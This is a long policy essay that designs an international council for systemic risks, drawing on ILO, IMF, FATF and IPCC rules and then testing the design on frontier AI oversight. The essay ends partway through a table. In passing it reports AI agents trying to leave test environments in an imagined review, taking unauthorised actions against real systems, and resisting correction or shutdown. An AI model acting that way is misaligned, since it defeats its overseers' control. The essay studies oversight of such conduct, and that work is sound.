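The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives votes to people outside government. Each member state sends four delegates to its annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually, so a country's delegates can oppose one another. A government must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations. If it sends only one of these two, that delegate may speak but not vote.

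A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. With 150 states there would be 600 delegates, and if all of them voted, 400 would have to vote in favour. The governments would have only 300 votes, so they could not adopt a convention alone even if unanimous. The employers would have 150 votes and would need 201 to block one, so they could not do so alone.

The ILO's conventions bind only the states that ratify them, although every government must put a new convention before its parliament or other competent authority. A group that loses the vote in Geneva can therefore still persuade governments not to ratify. Employers largely abstained when the conference adopted a convention on home work in 1996, and fewer than 20 states have ratified it.

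Under this model, companies could not complain that they had no say in the Council's rules. But its balance depends on employers and workers having opposed interests and well-organised representatives. Laboratories and AI companies have trade associations, while the people who would suffer from an accident mostly have no organisation to represent them. If the Council gave votes to the companies alone, it would strengthen the side that already has the most information. Companies should comment publicly on draft standards, and perhaps vote in technical committees, but have no vote on warnings or penalties.

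Scientists are also poorly suited to voting as a bloc because, unlike employers' representatives, they should represent the evidence rather than their own group. Giving scientists a fixed number of votes would encourage governments to influence which scientists received them.

### One vote under several rules

Suppose the Council has 150 member states, 100 developing and 50 developed, and proposes a stricter standard for high-risk laboratories. All of them vote, and 110 say yes, of which 90 are developing states and 20 are developed states.

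For the weighted version, suppose developed states hold 60 of every 100 votes. The largest has 16.5, roughly the American share at the IMF, and the other 49 share 43.5 equally. The developing states share the remaining 40 equally, so the 90 that vote yes have 36 votes. The 20 developed supporters add 33.4 if they include the largest state and 17.8 if they do not.

| Rule | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
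| Two-thirds of all states | 110 of 150, or 73% | Passes |
| Double majority: two-thirds overall and more than half of each group | 90% of developing states, 40% of developed states | Fails |
| Weighted votes, simple majority | 69.4% with the largest state, 53.8% without it | Passes |
| Weighted votes, 70% or 85% | The same | Fails |
| Consensus needed to adopt | 40 states opposed, and one objection is enough | Fails |
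| Consensus needed to reject | 110 states in favour, and one is enough | Passes |

Under the double majority, six more developed states would have to switch to yes, for a total of 26 out of 50. If the rule counted only states voting yes or no, as the Montreal Protocol's does, the motion could also pass if enough opponents abstained. If 11 of the 30 developed opponents did so, the yes side would win that group by 20 to 19. A government could therefore let a popular standard pass without endorsing it.

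The rule also lets the smaller group block a motion with fewer votes. If every state votes, 25 developed states, a sixth of the membership, can block a motion, but it would take 50 developing states to do so. Whether this is fair depends on who bears the cost. If most high-risk laboratories were in developed countries, then without this voting rule, developing states could use their majority to impose expensive requirements that hardly affected themselves.

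How states are grouped for a double majority matters as much as the percentages required. Developed and developing countries are sensible groups for ozone, where the treaty gave them different timetables, but less so for other risks. The Council could instead separate the states where a risk is concentrated from the rest. That would give the affected governments more say, but would also let them protect one another from scrutiny. A double majority is therefore suitable for setting standards but not for deciding whether a state has broken them.

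The IMF already uses a version of this rule to amend its treaty. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, an amendment needs the support of three-fifths of the members, or at least 115 of 191 countries, as well as 85% of voting power. Rapkin and Strand, whose 2006 work Petróczy also reviews, wanted the Fund to require majorities of both members and weighted votes more generally. In the laboratory example, the standard would pass with a simple majority of each.

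### The proposal for a ministerial council at the IMF

Another way to improve decisions is to have more powerful people make them. The IMF's Board of Governors has supreme authority but normally meets once a year. The Executive Board meets several times a week and is occupied with day-to-day work. Between them is the International Monetary and Financial Committee, a group of ministers that only advises. Shakow's *The Role of the International Monetary and Financial Committee in IMF Governance* describes it as mostly giving a ministerial "stamp of approval" to conclusions reached elsewhere.

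The Bretton Woods Committee, a Washington non-profit that supports the IMF and the World Bank, wants ministers to take binding decisions instead. *Strengthening the Bretton Woods Institutions to Meet 21st-Century Global Challenges* (Tiwari, 2024) sets out its proposal to give each institution a ministerial council with power over cross-border problems such as climate change, pandemics and cyberattacks. The two councils would meet together every year. The World Bank would have to create its council, while the IMF would only have to activate one that its treaty has allowed since the 1970s.

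This IMF council would have one councillor for each seat on the Executive Board, and votes would keep their present weights. A councillor who represents several countries could cast each country's votes separately, whereas an executive director must cast them as a block. Ethiopia shares a director with 16 other African countries, which together have 1.40% of the votes. On the council, Ethiopia could vote differently from them. Tiwari expects this freedom to let "coalitions of the willing" form across the usual groups, and thinks formal votes would avoid the inaction that often comes with consensus.

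John Lipsky, a former acting head of the IMF, makes a similar point in GlobalCapital's *A new ministerial council could unlock IMF paralysis, experts argue*. He says individual members "can cause problems" because the present committee has no voting rules. The IMF's own Independent Evaluation Office also called for activating the council in its 2008 evaluation, so that ministers would take the major decisions and hold management to account.

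Members have nevertheless left the council unused for almost five decades. Some executive directors have feared that it would reduce their authority, and some governments have not wanted a strong political body. Tiwari addresses the directors' concern by leaving daily operations with the Executive Board. The governments' opposition is harder to overcome because activating the council requires 85% of the votes, so the United States could block it.

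A U.S. Code provision, *Vote against establishment of Council* (1976), instructs the American governor to oppose the council if the United States would ever have a smaller vote there than its weighted vote in the Fund. The proposed council keeps the Fund's voting weights, so the instruction should not apply to it, though it would apply to a council in which every state had one vote.

Keeping the weights avoids that legal obstacle but leaves an old grievance about vote shares unresolved. Ethiopia could cast its own votes, but they would still be 0.09% of the total. William Dudley, who chairs the Bretton Woods Committee, accepts that a council is no substitute for changing the vote shares, though he thinks it could create pressure to change them. In 2009 an official committee led by Trevor Manuel, a former South African finance minister, proposed both activating the council and lowering the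 85% threshold to 70%, which would end the American veto. Manuel told GlobalCapital that such reforms fail because board members "don't give up what they have".

Voting prevents a few members from blocking decisions, but it does not resolve disagreement among the largest members. A ministerial council could direct the Fund's staff and money, but it could not oblige China or the United States to change its climate policy, because members' treaty duties would stay the same. The biggest contributors might also stop contributing if a majority often outvoted them.

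The Global Risk Governance Council should still have ministers who can take binding decisions on standards and penalties, as long as they have no say in the findings. An earlier plan for the IMF, published in GlobalCapital's *Three IMF experts offer their latest verdict*, separated these roles well. The IMF's managers would adopt the final version of its world forecast. Ministers would then debate it and make their own recommendations to governments, and they could reject the experts' advice but not rewrite it.

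Ministers would meet only once or twice a year, so somebody else has to supervise the staff. The G20's Eminent Persons Group recommended that boards set strategy and that managers run operations and answer for the results. Its report, *Making the Global Financial System Work for All* (2018), put the annual cost of the IMF's board at $70 million. The board of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which held four meetings a year and four more online, cost $2.7 million. The Council would have no loans to approve, so a board that meets occasionally should be enough, and it would also have less time to interfere with warnings.

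### Does government approval soften the science?

The clearest evidence that government approval can weaken a scientific summary comes from an IPCC meeting in Berlin in April 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter to the panel's leaders that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of his section of the draft summary. He wrote that they would approve only text that made no government uncomfortable. At the same meeting, governments removed figures showing emissions by country income group. The material remained in the full report, but far fewer people read the full report than the summary.

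One meeting may not be typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach and colleagues, 2016) compared successive drafts and found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer. Delegates often asked for explanations and examples. But length is a poor measure of a summary's strength, since qualifications also add words.

Scientists can also be too cautious without pressure from governments. Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, argue that climate scientists have tended to underestimate changes because their professional norms favor restraint and discourage dramatic claims. If so, excluding governments would remove only one cause of understated findings.

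Supporters of line-by-line approval reply that a government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily dispute the science when negotiations begin. The effect is real but limited. In October 2018, the IPCC's member governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report.

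The Montreal Protocol is evidence that governments can act on findings whose wording they have not approved. Its members vote on what to do, which may give them a strong enough sense of ownership. The comparison is not a fair test, because the ozone problem was narrower and cheaper to solve. It still suggests that the Council should start without line-by-line approval, and that those who want such approval should have to show that governments would ignore the science without it.

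If states insist on approving a summary, the experts should publish their own version before the approval meeting. Anyone could then compare the two texts, and a government that wanted a finding removed would have to defend the change in public. The IPCC releases its review drafts and comments only after it has finished a report, when most journalists have stopped covering it. The Council could also publish each requested change and name the state that requested it.

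Early publication can confuse readers with two versions of a summary, and governments may defend a position more stubbornly once the public knows it. The greater danger is that governments will apply pressure earlier, through the choice of authors. States should therefore be able to nominate experts but not select them, and the body that selects them should publish its reasons.

The Council could also protect its findings by adopting FATF's rule that only a consensus can change the assessors' text. The 40 states opposed to the laboratory standard could then attach a dissent to the scientific finding behind it, but they could not remove a sentence if even one other state wanted to keep it.

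## Testing the design on frontier AI

Frontier AI clearly passes the spillover test, because a flaw in one popular model reaches every country that uses it, and criminals can use a capable model to attack a bank anywhere in the world. But much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and their own governments may never have seen it. FATF assessors and IPCC authors, by contrast, mostly work with evidence that governments hold or scientists have published.

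### The bodies already watching AI

In May 2026 the IMF warned that cyberattacks using advanced AI could threaten global financial stability. Extreme losses from an attack could leave institutions short of funds, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026). Many firms rely on the same few software platforms and cloud providers, so an attack on one weakness could hit many of them at once. The IMF expected attackers to target poorer countries with weaker defences.

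The FSB's members discussed the same danger in June and noted that firms could make their problems worse by rushing repairs (FSB, 2026). On 31 August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked governments to support the "safe and responsible" release of models (FSB, 2026). He also wrote that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models (Seers, Reuters). These warnings concern what AI might do to banks and markets. Neither body examines the companies that build the models, and Bailey's letter went to finance ministers and central bankers, who seldom regulate those companies.

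The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider subject and fewer powers. The General Assembly resolution that created it in August 2025 provides for 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they are to write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They may not cover military uses and have no right to demand data from states or companies.

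The panel presents its summary to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other participants. The Dialogue covers subjects including safe development, the needs of developing countries and how national rules fit together, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The first session took place over two days in Geneva in July 2026, and its co-chairs published an 18-page summary in September. The next, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, should work towards "common understandings". According to the Center on International Cooperation, the universal membership that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes it hard to agree on anything substantial.

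The International AI Safety Report is older than either. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023. It is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites Bengio's 2026 work among its sources on the new risks of general-purpose models. Those risks include help with making weapons, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

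| Body | Binding participation | Mandatory surveillance | Peer review | Shared decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | No, it assesses research and not states | No | Partly: governments appoint the scientists, who write the findings |
| Global Dialogue | No | No | No | Partly: states meet experts and companies but decide little |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No, it assesses research and not states | No | Partly: scientists write, and governments nominate advisers |
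| IMF | Yes, for consultations and economic data | Yes, but of AI only through its economic effects | No | Partly: members' directors discuss what staff find |
| FSB | A political commitment | Yes, of the financial system | Yes, of financial regulation | Partly: it includes regulators and standard-setters but no AI scientists |

None of the five can put a question to an AI developer and insist on an answer.

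### An imagined review

This review is an illustration. The state of Arden does not exist, and neither do its companies or the findings below.

Arden hosts three companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold for a frontier model in a 2025 California law. It has joined the Council and, as the treaty requires, passed a law that obliges the companies to cooperate with reviewers. The treaty binds only states, so without this law the companies would have no duty to cooperate. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have to pass similar laws so that international inspectors can enter private chemical plants.

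| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Council sends its requests for data |
| 5 | Replies are due, and staff check them against one another |
| 6–7 | The review team visits |
| 8–9 | The government and the companies correct facts and ask for deletions |
| 11 | The Council publishes its report |
| 19 | Arden's reply is due |
| 37 | Staff return to check progress |

The Council asks Arden's government for its laws, the incident reports it has collected, the results of any pre-release tests it has run on models, and its emergency plan, including who can order a company to switch a model off. Each company has to report how much computing power it used for its largest models and which releases it plans. It also has to provide its safety test results, a record of incidents and near misses, and its complete internal risk reports. The Council also seeks information from sources that have no reason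 to make Arden look good. Cloud providers report how much computing power they sold to the three companies. Banks and power companies describe how far they depend on the models, and other member states report incidents they have traced to the models.

Twelve people make the visit: seven of the Council's technical staff, three regulators from other member states and two independent scientists. They spend two days with Arden's regulator, then split into one group per company. Each group interviews researchers without managers in the room and runs its own tests on the newest unreleased models. It uses the company's computers to read the most sensitive documents and takes no copies.

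They find that the regulator relies on the companies' public reports and has never tested an unreleased model. At two companies, AI tools have sped up research to about 1.8 times its earlier pace, but only one of them had told the regulator. The third company recorded six near misses in which an AI agent tried to leave its test environment. It reported none of them, because Arden's law covers only incidents that cause harm.

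The published report rates the government's oversight, sets out these findings and gives the number of deletions with a reason for each. A confidential annex describes a weakness in how one company guards its model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The annex is due for release in a year, by which time the company should have fixed the problem.

A second team of analysts, working only from public test scores, has not raised an alarm about the pace of research, so the Council issues a watch rather than a warning. Arden must act on the recommendations or explain why not. It agrees to collect reports of near misses but refuses to let its regulator delay a release, and the Council publishes the refusal. The Council can do no more, because Arden promised only to take part, not to follow the recommendations. Arden would have broken the treaty if it had barred the team from a company.

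### Getting evidence out of companies

The IMF's treaty lets members withhold data that would reveal an individual company's affairs. The Council would have to drop that exemption for AI developers, because a national average of three companies' safety tests would be useless.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest example of what outsiders can learn with good access. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

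METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. These numbers are rough, but nobody could have learned much about the cause from public scores alone.

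Access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what the company knew. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

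A sharp threshold causes this sort of problem because a value of 1.97 is legally below two but practically the same. The Council should ask companies for a range and publish it, rather than ask whether they are above or below a threshold.

The episode also shows that invited evaluators can still be critical. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But invited evaluators have little assurance about what they will be able to check or whether they will keep their access. Partway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

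A right of access in national law would settle the scope of a visit before it began, so a company could not narrow it partway through. Such a right would cost money. It would also be politically difficult, because host governments would have to impose a duty to give access on some of their most valuable companies. Those companies might respond by writing less down or by moving sensitive work to a state outside the Council.

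The United States is trying a voluntary version. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that in September six companies signed an accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Council could save itself some work by asking for the auditors' reports, but it would need to know who chose the auditors and what they were allowed to see.

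### Keeping up with the models

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would make about four months of the old progress in the 65 days that the IMF's Board has to finish a consultation. In the 29 weeks that FATF requires at minimum between a visit and the plenary, it would make 55 weeks of the old progress, or 41 if the figure for all developers, 1.4, is a better guide. By either measure, a FATF-style report on AI would describe models that the companies had probably replaced.

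METR published its assessment a week after its staff finished their work at Anthropic. But its companion review covered models from 15 July and appeared almost four months later, on 5 November.

The Council could keep a full review every year and add short updates each quarter. Reviewers would also return early after certain events, such as a serious incident, a model that used far more computing power than any before it, or an internal measure approaching the company's own warning threshold. Resident reviewers would be faster still. The IMF already has resident representatives in some countries, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October.

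The main cost would be specialist staff. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks and dealt with one question at one company. At that rate, examining ten developers twice a year would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or roughly 12 full-time people. Adding three more questions, for instance on biological weapons, cyberattacks and control of AI agents, would raise the number to nearly 50 people. The companies also want to hire the people qualified for this work. One member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

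Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The Council could also rotate its resident staff and require reviewers to wait before joining a company, but each of these rules would make recruitment harder.

### Commercial and military secrets

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check how it reached them.

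Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This argument has merit, because if faster AI research is the danger, publishing how to achieve it would increase that danger. But the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a particular case.

METR had negotiated one useful safeguard, the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended heavily on that material. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The Council should adopt the same practice, and it should also stop companies from deciding what is redacted. A company would propose each deletion on one of a few permitted grounds, such as that the text would help attackers or reveal a trade secret, and an independent officer with access to the full text would decide. A good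 model for these grounds is the IMF's rule that a government may remove market-sensitive material but not embarrassing material. The officer would be one more person who could leak the text or make a mistake, and companies would probably be less open with reviewers if they could not make the final decision.

Military secrets are harder to handle. The UN panel avoids them by excluding military uses, and the Council would probably have to start the same way, since no major power is likely to show foreign officials its weapons programmes. But the same general-purpose model can write a company's software and help plan a military operation, so a government could keep it from reviewers by giving a copy to its armed forces and declaring the model secret.

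The treaty could limit the exemption to specific uses and keep the underlying model open to review. Each report could also state how many models and facilities the government had excluded. The count would not reveal what was in them, but a rise every year would show that the exemption was covering more. Some states would refuse to publish even the count, because it could help a rival estimate the size of a military programme.

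### A review system with two main subjects

According to Schwab and colleagues, companies in the United States and China build most of the highly capable general-purpose models. France and Canada have Mistral and Cohere, but both developers fall below California's threshold by estimated computing power. Peer review is based on the assumption that reviewers will later face review themselves, which makes them fair and gives them relevant experience. For frontier AI, that would mean American and Chinese officials inspecting each other's companies. They would have the expertise, but also a strong incentive to take what they learned back to their own countries.

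The three regulators on the Arden team are a partial answer. Regulators from states without a frontier developer could examine how well a government supervises its companies, while the Council's technical staff handled anything a rival could copy. But some of the peers would be judging problems they had never faced. Host states would also complain that countries with nothing at stake were judging them, although the models affect those countries too.

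Other states need a lighter kind of review, based on what they can know. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and serious incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these four areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the twenty apart from the EU places a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the evaluation bodies lacked the power to act on what they found.

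| Subject | What a state without a frontier developer could report |
|---|---|
| Incidents | Harm within its borders, although reports often arrive through health, finance or other existing regulators |
| Dependence | Which banks, hospitals and utilities use which models |
| Testing | Results from its own evaluation body, for models it can get access to |
| Rules | What it prohibits, and whether anyone enforces it |
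| Model development | Very little |

These reports could still be valuable. The UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A public database counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but nobody knows how much of the rise comes from better reporting. Common definitions would help answer that. They would also help address a gap in the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues studied, which deal with what a person does with AI nearly four times as often as with what a system can do. Most of these prohibitions therefore take effect only after someone has misused AI.

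The survey is a draft based on documents, and it records which rules exist but not how well they work. It still suggests that the Council could collect useful information on incidents from many states fairly soon, but that it would learn about models under development only from the hosts.

### Pressure without loans

The IMF can put pressure on a borrower by withholding a loan instalment. Nobody lends to the United States or China on such terms, and the AI companies raise money on a scale the Council could never match. Investors are also unlikely to apply that pressure. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned in September 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors willing to buy shares after reading that would probably not be deterred by a critical review of Anthropic's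 host state.

Access to large markets is more promising. The EU already sets duties for developers who sell there, and other members could require that a model's host state had accepted a review. How much this would achieve depends on a dispute that Schwab and colleagues describe. One side argues that European rules have little effect elsewhere because a company can sell the same model everywhere and just do more paperwork for Europe. The other replies that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market costs too much. If the second view is right, a few big markets could set a standard for everyone. Their own citizens would face higher prices or go without some products, and the United States might retaliate.

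Financial supervisors could also ask banks to consider whether a supplier's host state takes part in reviews, much as banks consider FATF's lists. This measure is weak because, as Bailey warned, the financial sector depends on a handful of technology companies. A bank with no alternative supplier would note the risk and keep using the same one.

The Council could instead offer its members early technical details of new vulnerabilities, which would be worth having even for a major power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked at the UN in September for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and experts could share such information, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But using these details as an incentive would be awkward, since an attacker could exploit the same flaw in a state outside the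 Council and spread the damage from there.

### What governments say they would accept

The United States has repeatedly rejected the idea. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the country "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The White House had said much the same in February (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials also planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

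American conduct is a little more flexible than these statements. In May Washington announced that it would get access to companies' new models to evaluate them before release, so it does not object to examining models as such. It also asked the FSB for a report on good practice in financial firms' use of AI. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues. Washington most firmly opposes a general authority over AI. It may tolerate technical cooperation on a specific threat, particularly with allies, but there is no sign that it would let a Council team into an American company.

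China's public position is much friendlier. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). China also updated its own AI safety framework that month. A year later, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) still described China as open to international oversight within the UN.

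None of this amounts to consent to a review. China stopped its IMF consultations when it expected an unwelcome verdict, and it has not offered foreign officials access to its AI developers. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited a Reuters report that these two developers would brief the Council in September 2026. But *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting, listed the four outside speakers as Bengio and the heads of three Western companies. China's support also carries little risk while the United States refuses, because nobody can test whether China would accept a review.

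The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It also lets the European Commission demand documents and run its own evaluations. The Act is the nearest existing equivalent to the law that Arden passed. Critics say the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the Act and may not dare to enforce it against American companies. France, which chaired the September meeting, wanted states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any international dialogue should work by consensus.

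Developing countries do not have one position on AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called at the General Assembly for regulation of AI and large technology companies. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found. But many governments consider a fair share of computing power, skills and tools in local languages more urgent than preventing catastrophe. They have also had little part in writing the rules. No African state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI. A Council that asked these countries for incident data and gave them only warnings would probably meet the same resistance as the Pandemic Agreement, under which they fear they will supply pathogens without getting vaccines.

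The positions are closest on incident reporting. Bengio wants a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman has asked for fast and accurate reporting, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants the leading countries to share information on new safety risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and proposed systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier models. Reporting an incident requires much less of a company than a visit does, since the report describes something that has already gone wrong and need not reveal how the company trains its models. But the Council would learn nothing from incident reports about a dangerous model that had not yet caused an incident.

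## Where to place the council and how to start it

The United States opposes a general authority over AI, so the Council's founders cannot count on every major power to help create it. They could still set it up in several ways, but most of the quicker ones cannot bind states. Those that can would take years or let a few governments block the plan.

### The legal routes

The times below are rough judgements from past cases.

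| Route | Steps and votes | Likely time | Who could block it | Could it bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty body | Governments agree a text, usually by consensus, and each ratifies it | 3 to 10 years | No single state, but any can stay out | Yes, those that ratify |
| UN organ, with a Charter amendment | 129 of 193 members vote for it and 129 ratify, including the Security Council's five permanent members | 2 years at best | Any of the five | Yes, all UN members |
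| UN organ, without an amendment | The General Assembly passes a resolution, by two-thirds if the question is important | 1 to 2 years | More than a third of those voting | No |
| G20 body | Leaders agree by consensus | Under 1 year | Any member | No |
| IMF, under its present treaty | The Executive Board decides by a majority of votes cast | 1 to 2 years | Directors with half the votes | Only to existing duties |
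| IMF, with an amended treaty | 115 of 191 members accept, with 85% of voting power | 2 to 12 years | The United States alone | Yes, all IMF members |
| Coalition that others may join | The founders sign an agreement | Under 1 year, longer for a treaty | No outsider | Only if the agreement is a treaty |

A new treaty gives the founders the most freedom to choose which risks the council covers, what duties it imposes and how it votes. How long a treaty takes depends largely on whether the major powers want it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. Even after governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, it took more than four years to come into force. In the United States, a treaty normally needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, but Congress can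 also approve membership of an international body by ordinary legislation, as it did for the IMF.

Members have amended the UN Charter only three times, and the latest amendment took effect in 1973. The 1963 vote to enlarge the Security Council is mildly encouraging, because China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, was the only permanent member to vote in favour, yet all five had ratified the change by 1965. But that change left their vetoes intact, whereas the new systemic-risk Council would examine their own policies.

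Creating the council by General Assembly resolution would avoid the Security Council veto. In March 2006 the Assembly created the Human Rights Council by 170 votes to 4, over American opposition, and tasked it with reviewing every UN member. But the Assembly can only recommend that states cooperate with such a body. A council created this way could have peer review and shared decisions, but it could not require states to participate.

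The UN is also short of money. Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a programme budget of $3.3 billion for 2027, $40.8 million less than in 2026 (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026). The 2026 budget cut some 2,900 posts, according to *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), which puts unpaid dues to the regular budget at about $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. The United States owes much of this. It also leads a "Board of Peace", which the Toda Peace Institute's *From Reform to Reinvention* lists among the alternative platforms emerging alongside and outside the UN.

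The G20 can move much faster. Its leaders first met in November 2008, and by April 2009 they had created the FSB. In 2024 T20 Brasil, the group of think tanks attached to Brazil's G20 presidency, published a proposal for a task force on global catastrophic risk within the G20's working group on disasters. A coordinating body similar to the FSB could follow. The proposal acknowledges that members disagree about the subject, that new bodies may clash with existing ones, and that the G20 deals mainly with economics. A more immediate obstacle is that the G20 decides by consensus, so the United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, could block the plan alone.

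The IMF already has the staff and near-universal membership that the council would need. Its Board could add more about pandemics or AI to country reviews, as it did with spillovers in 2012, but only where those risks affect the economy or the monetary system. New duties would require an amendment to the IMF's Articles of Agreement, which can be very slow. An amendment on special drawing rights that the IMF's governors approved in 1997 took effect in 2009.

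A coalition can start work without the approval of other countries. FATF began with 16 members and now reaches most of the world through its regional bodies. The drawback is that the founders write rules that others later have to accept. FATF's first blacklist, which named only non-members, shows why outsiders might resent this. The most workable plan is probably to begin with a coalition that gives developing countries seats from the start, then negotiate a treaty once it has produced results.

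### The Global Resilience Council

Kostakos and Gleckman proposed a Global Resilience Council to do for non-military threats what the Security Council does for military ones. It could declare that a serious threat to human security existed, send fact-finding missions and issue voluntary guidelines. If the states or companies responsible did not comply, it could impose financial penalties or cut their trade links. Scientists, local authorities, businesses, unions and other groups would advise it and help carry out its decisions.

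Kostakos and Gleckman argue that the General Assembly could set up their council without amending the UN Charter, by acting jointly with the governing bodies of WHO, other UN agencies and the international financial institutions. A council created this way could probably not impose sanctions, though it could send missions and issue guidelines. The founding bodies cannot give it a power they lack, and under the Charter only the Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions. Each founding body would also have to agree under its own voting rules, so a refusal by the IMF's largest shareholders could keep the Fund out.

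They wanted the G7's 2022 communiqué to support a new forum of this kind within the UN, ahead of a planned Summit of the Future. The agreement adopted at that summit in September 2024 did not create a council in its section on global shocks.

### The emergency platform

Guterres first made a more modest proposal in 2021. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) gives the details. In a "complex global shock", such as Covid-19, he would convene an emergency platform of governments, UN agencies, financial institutions, companies and experts. He would first consult the president of the General Assembly and others, and consider how severe, widespread and complicated the crisis was and whether an existing body could handle it. Agencies would lend staff from a list prepared in advance, and existing budgets would cover the initial costs. The platform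 would last for a fixed period, which he could extend.

Guterres said from the beginning that the platform would not be a standing body. The negotiators kept that limit in their drafts but later dropped the platform from the text.

| Text | What it gives the Secretary-General | Is there a standing body? |
|---|---|---|
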